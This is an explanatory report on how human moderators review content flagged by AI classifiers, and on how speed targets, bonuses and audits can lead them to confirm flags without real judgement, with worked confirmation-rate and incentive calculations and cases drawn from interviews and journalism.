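# Speed targets and the human review of content flagged by AI

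## How flagged content is reviewed and how moderators are measured

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, pictures, videos and comments may stay on an online service. On large platforms, software does most of the searching by scanning uploads and flagging items that probably break a rule. The platform removes some flagged items at once and sends others to a moderator, a person who looks at each item and decides whether the flag was right.

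Moderators are there to catch the software's mistakes, but they have targets for how many items they review an hour and how often they agree with the auditors who recheck a sample of their decisions. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how these targets affect the review, and in particular about when moderators stop judging the item and let the flag stand.

### From upload to appeal

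In a hypothetical case, a woman posts a photograph of a placard at a demonstration to condemn the slur on it. The platform forbids slurs but lets users quote one to criticise it, so her post breaks no rule. The steps her post goes through are real and come mostly from *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023). In that report Ofcom, the British communications regulator, outlined a typical process after talks with six companies, including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. Every real platform differs from this process in some way.

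Software first compares each upload with databases of material already known to break the platform's rules. These databases often hold digital fingerprints rather than copies, and companies share some of them, such as those for child sexual abuse material. A match blocks publication without human review. Near-copies are harder to handle, and a platform may remove them automatically or send them to a person for confirmation, according to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three pictures: a misleading public-health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and an almost identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. The software should catch the first two and leave the third alone, a distinction that is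 fairly easy for people but harder for software.

The placard photograph is new, so it matches nothing and goes live within seconds. At about the same time, a classifier, a model trained on earlier human decisions, gives it a score predicting how likely it is to break a particular rule. At Meta, a separate system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it less) or send it to a reviewer.

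Platforms usually turn a score into an action by using two thresholds. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a platform removing everything above the upper threshold, leaving up everything below the lower one, and sending the posts in between to human reviewers. Reviewers are scarce (Facebook had about 15,000 for 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023), so this rule reserves their time for borderline posts, where the machine's best guess is most likely to be wrong.

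Lykouris and Weng think fixed thresholds are crude because two posts with the same score can differ a good deal in how uncertain that score is, and a band that suits a quiet hour will overwhelm reviewers in a busy one. They would admit a post to the queue only when the loss from leaving the machine's guess unchecked outweighs the delay from adding the post. Their model also assumes that a reviewer who looks at a post sees whether it is really harmful. The middle band is useful only if something like this is true, since a reviewer who merely repeats the machine's guess adds nothing but delay.

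Most removals never involve the middle band. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Social Media Today reported these figures from the company's filing under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to publish them. People were involved in the remaining removals, roughly six million. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation records from eight very large platforms, found that software enforced the vast majority of decisions, though the companies differed markedly.

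The share of removals made by software depends as much on the kind of rule as on the company. Ofcom cites Pinterest's figures for the last quarter of 2022, when fully automated tools took down 99% of the posts removed as spam and 3% of those removed for self-harm and harmful behaviour. Platforms also let software remove more when they are short of moderators, as some did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

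Human moderators mainly review content that AI can't classify with confidence, along with a few other kinds. According to *Content moderation*, TikTok's systems may also send them videos with a high number of views, even if no one has reported them. Meta lets its technology settle the user reports it can analyse, so only some reach moderators. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still making the most complex and high-impact decisions.

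The photograph scores high, but not high enough for automatic removal, so it waits for human review. It may stay visible in the meantime, perhaps demoted. Platforms consider more than an item's age when deciding what to review first. Meta has disclosed three criteria for ordering its queue: how likely a reviewer is to confirm a violation, how fast the post is spreading, and how severe the harm would be. These criteria can conflict. Ofcom asks readers to compare a post suspected of serious abuse that 100 people an hour are viewing with a milder, less certain one that 10,000 an hour are viewing. The queue also has no natural end, because beyond the content flagged with high confidence there is always a larger pool flagged with less. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that items go to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise.

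Ranking by likelihood puts the flags most likely to be right at the front, so a moderator may see a long run of correct flags before reaching the placard.

When the moderator reviews the photograph, she can remove it, leave it up, or pass it to a more experienced colleague. Removal may also bring a penalty for the user, such as a temporary ban on posting. Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so if she wrongly removes the photograph, her mistake can become a training example that labels a post condemning a slur as a violation.

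"Approve" is ambiguous because, on some platforms, approving a post means leaving it up, while approving a flag means taking the post down. In this report, confirming a flag means deciding that the item breaks the rule, which is also how Ofcom uses the word. Clearing an item means deciding that it doesn't. A false flag is a flag on an item that breaks no rule, such as the flag on the placard.

Users whose posts are removed can normally appeal, and on TikTok the appeal goes to a moderator. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act began to apply. That is a large number of mistakes, but the 30% is not an error rate for moderators, because it does not separate human decisions from automated ones and covers only decisions that users appealed.

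### Who employs moderators, and what the employer counts

Platforms employ some moderators directly, but many work for outsourcing firms, often in countries where wages are lower, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* explains. Meta's Barcelona moderators, for example, worked from 2018 for the Canadian firm Telus International, which laid off 2,062 people in 2025 when Meta ended the contract. A union has since sued both companies. Meta's lawyer told the court that the relationship with the local employer was "purely commercial", according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*.

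A platform that outsources review sees that work mostly through metrics. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* warns that companies use the same name for different metrics and different names for the same one. Four terms matter most.

Review time, which the industry also calls handling time, is the number of seconds between opening an item and making a decision on it. Moderators in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance have an average of 45 to 60 seconds per item, according to Alliancy's *Teleperformance mis en demeure*.

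A throughput target sets the number of items a moderator must decide in an hour or a shift. It is the inverse of the time allowed per item. For a moderator who works without pausing, a target of 60 items an hour leaves one minute for each, and a target of 80 leaves 45 seconds.

The quality score is the share of a moderator's audited decisions that the auditor agrees with. TSPA's closest term is "quality rate", and the error rate is the remainder. The auditor may be another reviewer, a policy specialist or a dedicated quality checker, so the score measures agreement with a second person, which is not quite the same as being correct. TSPA sorts errors into false positives, false negatives, wrong selections and technical errors. Removing the placard photograph would be a false positive. A plain quality score would count that error the same as leaving up a real threat, so TSPA thinks the breakdown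 matters where one kind of error is especially serious.

A service-level agreement, or SLA, sets a target time for some part of the process, and the platform tracks how many cases miss it. The target may apply to review time or to response time, which runs from a user's report to the decision and is mostly time spent waiting in the queue. A platform can shorten the wait by hiring more moderators, sending fewer items to review, or having each moderator work faster, but only the last reduces the time a moderator spends on each item.

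### Reading a confirmation rate

The confirmation rate is the share of flags that moderators confirm, and it matters to anyone who suspects moderators of confirming flags without review. The industry's closest equivalent is the action rate, the percentage of closed cases that end in a removal or some other measure. TSPA considers a high action rate often desirable, since it can mean that reviewers are spending their time on content that breaks the rules. A critic may conclude from the same high rate that moderators aren't reviewing the flags at all.

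The number by itself supports neither reading, because it mixes up how good the flags are with what the reviewer does with them. Let p be flag precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rule. Let h be the share of true flags that the reviewer confirms, and f the share of false flags that she confirms. Then

confirmation rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose p = 0.9, so that of 1,000 flagged items 900 break the rule and 100 do not. A careful but fallible reviewer with h = 0.95 and f = 0.20 confirms 855 of the true flags and 20 of the false ones, 875 in all. A perfect reviewer confirms only the 900 true flags. A reviewer who confirms nine items in ten at random, without looking at them, also confirms 900 on average, made up of 810 true flags and 90 false ones.

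| Reviewer | h | f | Confirmation rate | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 100% |
| Random, nine in ten | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 82% |

A perfect reviewer and one who decides without looking at the content have the same confirmation rate, while a careful reviewer has a lower one. A high confirmation rate therefore does not prove that moderators have stopped reviewing. Column f identifies the random reviewer.

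The problem gets worse as the software improves. At p = 0.9, raising f from 0 (clearing every false flag) to 1 (confirming every one) raises the confirmation rate by only ten percentage points, and at p = 0.98 by only two. Calculating f from the confirmation rate doesn't help much either, because the calculation divides by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in f. Measuring f properly requires a set of flags already known to be false.

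The platform also partly controls flag precision. If it raises the lower threshold, weak flags drop out of the queue, and p and the confirmation rate both tend to rise even though moderators behave exactly as before. Published precision figures don't show what p is in the human queue, either. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok reported that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025, but the software made those decisions alone. The flags it passes to people are probably less reliable.

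In this report, ratification means confirming a flag without making a judgement of one's own that could have gone the other way, as the random reviewer does. A high f is evidence of ratification, but some employers want a high f. TSPA gives the example of an imminent risk of serious physical harm, where it may be worth accepting several wrongful removals to avoid one miss. A moderator following that instruction will confirm many false flags even while reading every post. The test is whether she confirms true flags more often than false ones. If f is as high as h, her decision gives no information about whether the post broke the rule.

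Ratification differs from automation bias, although the two often occur together. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. A moderator with this bias sees the flag and reads the photograph of the placard as hate speech, though she would have read it correctly without the flag. Another moderator may not trust the flag at all but confirm it anyway because she has forty items left before her break. Both moderators produce a high f, but hiding the flag might help the first and would do little for the second, who needs more time or a different target.

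People disagree about how high f is in working queues and what platforms should do about it, and there are three main positions. Critics of the targets say that speed quotas and agreement scores make moderators follow the AI. Defenders of human review say that moderators still correct enough of the AI's mistakes to be worth having, even under those targets. Others, increasingly including Meta, say that software should do the routine review and people should handle only appeals, the hardest cases and the testing of the software.

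## The case that targets make moderators follow the flag

People who study moderation as labour, and many who have done the job, argue that a moderator with a speed target ends up doing what the software suggests. To tell an attack from a quotation, she has to read the post, find out what it is replying to and remember which exception applies. If the target doesn't leave her time for this, she needs a quicker way to decide, and the flag provides one, especially when the software also highlights the offending words. If she could also lose a month's bonus or her job for falling behind, she will probably follow the flag.

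On this view, it makes little difference how conscientious moderators are. Longer guidelines would not help much either, because moderators would have no time to apply them. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral researcher who interviewed moderators in India, said in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) that "meeting targets with accuracy under their employment conditions just isn't reasonable".

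Critics argue that hurried moderators err towards agreeing with the AI. They expect these moderators to confirm false flags almost as readily as true ones, so that f rises towards h. This is a stronger claim than that haste causes mistakes, since haste alone would produce mistakes of every kind, including true flags that moderators wrongly clear.

### Sixteen moderators in India

The most detailed support comes from Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, published in *New Media & Society*. They interviewed 16 commercial content moderators in India, who reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. They also watched moderators at work through shared screens, so part of their evidence doesn't depend on what moderators remember or choose to tell.

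In an eight-hour shift, the moderators routinely received about 1,500 items that software or users had flagged. That left 19 seconds per item without breaks, or about 17 with an hour off. In that time a moderator had to apply long internal guidelines, which the platforms kept changing, and be right at least 95% of the time.

In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article about a study of moderators, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas wrote that those on tight timelines "frequently follow the tools' cues mechanically". Software helped moderators in the study by detecting certain words, transcribing speech and scanning pictures. One woman moderated text and images, and her supervisor had told her to make sure that no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. During a screen-sharing session, the researchers saw her remove flagged words without considering the context.

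Suppose a tool like hers read the placard in the photograph from the demonstration and highlighted the slur. Under that instruction, the moderator has to remove the slur, even though the woman who posted it was condemning it. A moderator who follows the instruction exactly confirms true and false flags alike, so h and f both equal 1 for highlighted words. This is ratification, and in this case someone observed it directly.

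It is less clear that the target caused it. As long as such an order stands, a moderator who obeys it would remove the same words even if she had ten minutes for each profile. The supervisor may have given the order because of the target, which is roughly how Chatterjee and colleagues read it, but they interviewed moderators, not supervisors.

More time might not be enough even if the order weren't a problem. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the tools that fill the queue often separate an item from the conversation around it. A moderator who sees a comment on its own can't tell whether it is a joke between friends, however long she looks at it.

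A second moderator, a 28-year-old who reviewed audio for an Indian social media platform, by contrast skipped items flagged for de-ranking (demotion), the researchers observed. De-ranking an item took four steps on her screen, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She said she would never recommend de-ranking because of the time it took. Such items, including impersonations, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms took a different shortcut and removed items they should have de-ranked.

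Her case doesn't fit the claim that targets make moderators follow the flag. The items she skipped were flagged too, and she skipped them because acting on them was slow. Both women did whatever took the least time, which meant following the flag on highlighted words and leaving impersonations for someone else. It is more accurate to say that a moderator under a tight target takes the quickest option, which is often but not always to confirm the flag.

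This also affects which remedies would work. Chatterjee and colleagues want platforms to ease targets and offer more secure jobs, but also propose changes to the software: a rulebook that moderators can consult quickly, separate queues for each kind of violation, and the same number of steps for every action. Equalising the steps would remove the audio moderator's reason for avoiding de-ranking, even if her target stayed the same, but it would not help the woman with the yellow words.

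The researchers found another short cut, which depends less on the flag. Over time, moderators reduce the guidelines to a list of dos and don'ts, mostly clear-cut violations that they can recognise at once. In the journal paper, Chatterjee and colleagues describe decisions as a mixture of recognising patterns, personal perception, knowledge shared among colleagues, and finding faster ways to work. Moderators apply what they learn from one decision to the next. The researchers argue that the process is "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", which suggests that a moderator looks for a decision that seems reasonable and worries less about whether similar posts get the same treatment. A moderator who works from a private list like this is still using her own judgement, though a crude one, and could clear a flag that matches nothing on the list.

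Sixteen interviews can establish that moderators do these things and explain how, but they can't show how common the behaviour is among the tens of thousands of people who do this work. An interview study also can't isolate the effect of the target, because it has no second group reviewing the same items with more time. The screen-sharing is harder to dismiss. People usually take more care when they know a researcher is watching, so the moderator probably wasn't being unusually careless that day.

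### How fast moderators work elsewhere

Reports from other countries describe similar workloads, and some describe a much faster pace. For *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed nine people in Colombia who had moderated TikTok videos for Teleperformance. One, whom the article calls Álvaro, had to review 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. Others had targets of 900 to 1,000, or 200 to 250 if they reviewed longer videos of up to a minute.

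More testimony comes from *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), for which the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Some of them labelled data for training AI models and did not moderate posts. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an Equidem investigator quotes a moderator in Colombia whose employer worked for Meta and for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. He had to review 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, averaging 7 to 12 seconds each.

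These numbers don't add up to a full working day. At 12 seconds each, 1,000 cases take three hours and twenty minutes, and 700 cases at 7 seconds take less than an hour and a half. Álvaro's 900 videos at 15 seconds take three and three-quarter hours, although his shift had seven working hours. Perhaps moderators spend the rest of the time waiting for items to load or choosing the rule that applies, or perhaps the seconds they quote are a limit on viewing alone and the decision takes extra time. The articles don't explain the gap. Moderators may therefore have more time for each item than the lowest figures suggest, but even if Álvaro had spread his target over all seven hours, he would have had only 28 seconds to watch each video and decide.

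Other accounts give more time or no exact figure. *Engineered precarities* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations about moderation and data work. One expert mentioned a limit of 50 seconds per task, close to the 45 to 60 seconds that Alliancy reported for Teleperformance's moderators in Nairobi. A participant at one of the consultations described workers who could not risk a single mistake. Another expert knew of moderators who could not skip any item, or "ticket". The report doesn't name the employers, so these may be three different workplaces. The audio moderator in India could leave an awkward item for someone else, but a moderator who can't skip has to confirm or clear it within the time limit.

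For *The People Behind the Screens* (2025), the international trade union federation UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers. A moderator in Tunisia told the union that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that staff watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up. "There's no time to think," the moderator said. At one site, moderators had to watch two streams of content at once.

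Moderators had accuracy targets before most of these reports were written. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) described moderators in Arizona, employed by the outsourcing firm Cognizant, who started with a score of 100 and risked their jobs once it fell below 95. According to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), the target at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, was 98%, and many moderators apparently couldn't reach it.

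| Place and employer | Year of report | Items to review | Seconds per item | Accuracy demanded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Cognizant for Facebook | 2019 | not given | not given | 95% | Newton |
| Florida, Cognizant for Facebook | 2019 | not given | not given | 98% | SiliconANGLE |
| Colombia, Teleperformance for TikTok | 2022 | 900 a day | about 15 | figure not given | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
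| Colombia, a contractor for Meta and ByteDance | 2025 | 700–1,000 a shift | 7–12 | not given | IHRB |
| India, employers not named | 2025 | about 1,500 a shift | 15–20 | 95% | University of Queensland; Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Tunisia, employer not named | 2025 | more than doubled in a year | not given | not given | UNI Global Union |
| Place and employer not named | 2026 | not given | 50 | not given | GIZ |

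The figures come from moderators and people who interviewed them, and cover different kinds of content. Fifteen seconds may be plenty of time to review a blurry photograph of a cat but far too little to review an argument in which two people accuse each other of supporting a massacre.

A report from the years of the Cognizant articles suggests that high accuracy targets did not guarantee accurate review. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), written for New York University's Stern School of Business, Paul Barrett noted that software and users flagged about three million items a day for Facebook's reviewers. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had acknowledged that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. From these figures, Barrett estimated about 300,000 mistakes a day. An overall error rate above 10% is hard to reconcile with contractors' accuracy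 targets of 95% and 98%. Either many moderators missed their targets, auditors agreed with many of the mistakes, or Facebook and its contractors were counting different things. Barrett's total also combines wrongful removals with violations that reviewers left up, so it doesn't show whether reviewers were following the flags.

### What a missed target costs

Álvaro received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance" after reviewing only 700 videos in one shift. Moderators who receive a notice lose that month's bonus, which for him could add 300,000 pesos to a base salary of 1.2 million. He could also lose it by returning late from a break or missing his accuracy target. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he usually earned close to the base salary. Some of his colleagues usually got the bonus, while one thought it impossible to earn. Neither TikTok nor Teleperformance answered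 the detailed allegations, but both said they were committed to their employees' wellbeing.

Bonuses make up a larger part of pay in some other places. Many moderators told UNI Global Union that productivity bonuses were up to half of their earnings. Equidem found shares of up to 70%, and one man in Ghana put his at 72%, according to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of Equidem's report. Equidem wants companies to cap bonuses at 25% of total pay.

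About 150 Teleperformance moderators in Accra, Ghana, review content flagged on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Wilmot and Hall (2025) reported in *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* that "opaque targets" determined whether these moderators earned enough to get by. Teleperformance replied that their base pay was more than double the minimum wage (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse*, 2025).

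Reporting by the same organisation also gives a reason not to generalise from the worst accounts. Over two and a half years, its reporters spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. In *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), the reporter Niamh McIntyre wrote that employers had fired several of them for missing targets, but that many moderators found their targets attainable and opinions varied a great deal by company and team. If the critics are right about the effect of targets, teams with attainable ones should confirm fewer false flags than teams whose targets leave no time to think, but her interviews didn't cover that comparison.

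Penalties for slowness explain why a moderator hurries, but not why she would agree with the machine. To explain that, the critics must also show that disagreeing with it can harm her. The closest testimony comes from a former moderator in Nairobi, whom AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) calls Vivian. She said that "disagreements with automated quality assessments" could affect bonuses, shifts and job security, as could small drops in productivity.

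Automated quality assessment software grades moderators' decisions, and it may be separate from the software that flags content. If the two share a model, or if the grader was trained on moderators' earlier confirmations of flags, then when a moderator clears a false flag, the grader will often mark it as an error. It's unclear from Vivian's account whether either was true at her firm. Another moderator, Aman, who comes from Ethiopia's Tigray region and reviewed posts about the war there, said that the system began to flag very ambiguous content and that this hurt moderators' scores and bonuses. Someone in his position might stop overruling the flags, although he doesn't say that he did. AlgorithmWatch gathered these accounts through a confidential survey and direct contact with workers, and doesn't report how many people replied.

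UNI Global Union describes a harsher penalty at some companies, where a moderator who made an error had to rewatch the same disturbing material until she reached the judgement the company considered correct. Moderators who have been through that have a strong reason to guess the expected answer the first time. A moderator in Colombia complained to the union that the quality standard changed every month, which would make the answer harder to guess.

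Moderators aren't always expected to remove content, however. Moderators in Hyderabad told The Guardian in 2023 that managers sometimes instructed them to leave up videos they would rather have removed, such as killings of animals, according to Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*. If software had flagged those videos, the managers' instructions would have lowered the confirmation rate. Pay and discipline give moderators a reason to agree with whoever grades them, and the grader may not agree with the flag.

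None of these investigations measured how often moderators confirmed flags, let alone how often they confirmed false ones. Several don't establish how items reached the queue. Some of the videos Álvaro reviewed may not have been flagged, since TikTok also sends moderators videos simply because they are popular.

Outside researchers have trouble getting better evidence. Many moderators sign non-disclosure agreements, and a researcher writing for the Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* describes the methods for studying offshore moderation in India as uncertain. Much of the remaining evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Mathenge, Okinyi and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, include members of the African Content Moderators Union. Gebrekidan (2024), who has published her own account of the work, was one of 260 Facebook moderators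 in Nairobi who lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract in 2023. They know the work firsthand, as few academics do, but people with grievances are more likely to come forward. The platforms could settle much of this, because they log moderators' decisions and could check how often moderators upheld a sample of known false flags under different targets. For outsiders, experiments on time limits are the nearest substitute.

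### A father's medical photographs

Kashmir Hill's *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, August 2022) documents a case in which a person confirmed a false flag. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. He photographed it with his phone, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cured it.

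Mark's phone had copied the photographs to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. The pictures were new, so the flag came from a classifier. A human reviewer then looked at the material and confirmed the flag. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs, and he lost his email, contacts and phone number. The company also reported him, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

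Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. The police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark then sent Google the police report, and the company still refused.

Hill's reporting doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the photographs, whether the reviewer had a speed target, or what that target was. Critics of speed targets could still argue that a reviewer with only a few seconds would see a naked child and a flag for the most serious offence on the list, and confirm the flag. Google offered a different explanation. Claire Lilley, who ran its child safety operations, said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. She added that a later check of the account had found another item that Google considered problematic, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

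If Lilley's account is right, the reviewers looked for signs of a medical problem and missed them. Automation bias could explain that, since someone who expects abuse may overlook a swelling, but so could a lack of medical training. If Google told reviewers to confirm flags when in doubt, that rule may also have contributed. By the time Google turned Mark down again, it had had several months and a police report, so time pressure can't easily explain that refusal.

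## Why confirming a flag can be the cheapest answer

A moderator who confirms flags without reading the posts may have learned from experience that reading them does her more harm than good. She need not be lazy or especially trusting of the software. Whether she is right depends on what the platform pays the outsourcing firm for, what the firm rewards and punishes, and how auditors check her decisions.

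### From the contract to the moderator

Platforms and outsourcing firms keep most of their contracts secret, but some of the terms are public. TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm, said in its annual report for 2023 that many of its client contracts include deadlines and requirements for service levels and quality. If its staff miss those requirements, or a client merely believes they have made errors, TaskUs may lose revenue and possibly the client. Its five largest clients provided 41% of its revenue that year, and some contracts let the client leave early without cause. Annual reports list risks whether or not they have come true, so this doesn't show how often clients have cut payments.

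Accenture, once Facebook's largest moderation contractor, sent Facebook a monthly invoice listing the hours its moderators had worked and the volume of content they had reviewed, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2021. Accenture earned $50 or more for each hour an American moderator worked, while starting pay in some US cities was $18. One moderator in Austin, Texas, reviewed 500 to 700 posts a shift. If Accenture billed $50 for each of his eight hours, Facebook paid between 57 and 80 cents a post. When moderators speed up, the platform saves money if it is billed by the hour, and the outsourcing firm gains if it is paid per item. Moderators face pressure to work faster under both contracts, from the platform under the first and from the outsourcing firm under the second.

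Moderators in India face this pressure as monthly targets. In *Who moderates my social media?*, Ahmad (2023) drew on 35 interviews with moderators, managers, trade unionists and others. She found that agreements between platforms and suppliers are based on measurable standards, such as the amount of content and the time taken. The platform writes the rules for content, and the supplier handles wages and discipline. A moderator who misses her targets is first formally warned, then moved to simpler work, and eventually given notice. Notice usually lasts one to three months, during which she can apply for another project at the firm but doesn't receive her usual wages.

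The Aapti Institute notes that quotas can also lead people who fall short to work unpaid. A moderator who spends longer reading flagged content may therefore lose part of her bonus or her free time.

Moderators can also be penalized for errors. Accenture's moderators told The New York Times that they could lose their jobs if they were wrong more than 5% of the time. Facebook had told Cognizant to put accuracy above every other metric at its site in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator there, whom Newton calls Miguel, had no fixed quota. He spent less than 30 seconds on each item and decided up to 400 a day, but managers asked him to explain himself when the number fell into the 200s. A moderator in Europe gave a similar range, 250 to 350 items a day, in The Hill's *Facebook content moderators demand pay hike*. Over eight hours, that is an average of 82 to 115 seconds per item.

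### When reading pays

Suppose a moderator can either confirm a flag at once or read the post first, which takes t extra seconds. Each second is worth w to her, so reading costs w × t. Reading helps her only if the flag is false, she notices that it is false, and an auditor would later have picked that item and marked her confirmation as an error. With p for flag precision, let d be the share of false flags that reading catches, a the share of decisions that auditors check, and L what an audited error costs her. Reading pays when

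a × L × (1 − p) × d > w × t

Suppose, for illustration, that auditors check 3% of decisions, 90% of flags are right, and reading a post takes a reviewer 15 extra seconds and catches 80% of false flags. The chance that reading one post saves her from an audited error is 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.0024. On average, she avoids one audited error for every 417 posts she reads, which takes about 104 extra minutes. Reading is worthwhile for her only if avoiding an audited error is worth more than that much of her time.

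The audit rate in this example is close to a documented rate at Phoenix, where auditors checked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions a week (3.3% to 4%). The other numbers are guesses, so it helps to see how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Readings per audited error avoided | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 417 | 104 minutes |
| Auditors check 10% of decisions | 125 | 31 minutes |
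| Reading takes 5 extra seconds | 417 | 35 minutes |
| 98% of flags are right | 2,083 | 8 hours 41 minutes |
| She reads only doubtful flags, half of them right | 83 | 21 minutes |

Better flagging software weakens a moderator's incentive to read the content, because fewer of its flags are false. Cutting the reading time to a third strengthens that incentive as much as tripling the audit rate. TSPA lists ways to cut review time, such as highlighting keywords in long paragraphs and marking the relevant moment in a video. These may help a moderator check a flag, but they also make it easier to act on the highlighted word alone.

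A moderator's wage is the right price for her time only if she can fall behind without consequences. If she can, she should read every post, because the 104 minutes are worth $26 at the $15 an hour Phoenix moderators earned, and an error that might cost her her job surely costs more than that. But Álvaro, the TikTok moderator in Colombia, had 900 videos to review in seven working hours, with about 15 seconds to view each. Another 15 seconds per video would have brought the total to seven and a half hours, so he would have missed his target and lost his bonus. An error would have threatened the same bonus only if an auditor found it and it pulled his score below the required level.

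In the model, moderators either read a post in full or don't read it at all, but real moderators can also skim. Suppose a three-second glance catches 40% of false flags and the full 15 seconds catch 80%. The glance is worthwhile if an audited error is as bad for the moderator as losing more than 42 minutes, but the remaining 12 seconds are worthwhile only if it is as bad as losing more than 167. Moderators would then often stop after the glance. They would catch a false flag on a picture of a cat but miss the one on the placard, where the slur is obvious and the condemnation takes longer to find.

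Moderators do not respond only to penalties. Some of those Ahmad interviewed shared their managers' view that the work protected the world from harmful content. Miguel applied the policy diligently even when it made no sense to him. The inequality describes the pressure on a moderator, but some people will read carefully despite it.

### What a 95% target can detect

An employer who worries about unread confirmations might expect a demanding quality target to prevent them. Assume for now that auditors are always right. With h and f again for the shares of true and false flags that a moderator confirms, her expected score is

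quality score = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

A moderator who confirms every flag has h = 1 and f = 1, so her score equals the flag precision, p. If p is above 95%, she can expect to meet a 95% target without opening any posts.

At p = 0.9, she would score only 90% by confirming everything, so she has to do some reading. If she never clears a true flag, she can reach the 95% target by catching half of the false ones and confirming the rest. Under the 98% target at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, she would have to catch 80% of the false flags.

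These calculations make reading posts look better than it is, because reviewers who read them sometimes wrongly clear true flags. The careful reviewer from the earlier example confirmed 95% of true flags and 20% of false ones. The table compares her with someone who confirms every flag.

| Flag precision | Score for confirming everything | Score for the careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 92% |
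| 90% | 90% | 93.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 94.25% |
| 98% | 98% | 94.7% |

The careful reviewer misses the 95% target in every row. Once precision rises above about 94%, she also scores worse than the colleague who doesn't read, because there are so many true flags that her occasional mistakes on them outnumber the false flags she catches. Above that level, an employer who ranked the two by score would wrongly favor the colleague.

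Her mistakes also weaken the case for reading at all. In the example with p = 0.9, wrongly clearing 5% of true flags cancels more than half the benefit of reading. For reading to be worthwhile, the penalty for an audited error would have to equal almost four hours of her time, up from 104 minutes.

Small audits also make the score depend partly on luck. If auditors check 50 decisions and score only those, a moderator can make two errors and still meet a 95% target, but a third lowers her score to 94%. A moderator who confirms every flag would pass about 11% of the time at p = 0.9 and 92% of the time at p = 0.98. One who is right on exactly 95% of all her decisions would fail 46% of the time. L therefore changes from one error to the next, because the first may have no consequences for her and the third could put her job at risk.

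Actual scores were often below target. Phoenix never held 95% for long and stood at about 92% when Newton wrote his article. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the Tampa site regularly missed 98%. If the moderators had received only software flags with a precision above 95%, and auditors had judged them correctly, confirming every flag would have scored higher than Phoenix did. But their queues also contained posts that users had reported, and the moderators had to give a reason for each removal, so if Miguel rightly removed a post but cited the wrong rule, it counted as an error.

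That requirement makes blind confirmation riskier. Suppose 95% of flags are right, but a moderator who hasn't read the post picks the right rule only 90% of the time. Her score drops to 85.5%. This protection disappears if the screen shows which rule the software flagged the post under, or if every item in her queue concerns the same rule. Giving each kind of violation its own queue would save moderators time with the guidelines, but it would also make it less risky to confirm flags without reading the posts.

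### When the auditor sees the flag

The calculations so far assume an auditor who knows the right answer. At Phoenix, the first auditor was another Cognizant employee, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, and Facebook's own staff then checked a sample of the auditors' decisions. Miguel told Newton that the resulting number was "fake," because allowing an obvious heroin sale counted as correct if the auditor allowed it too.

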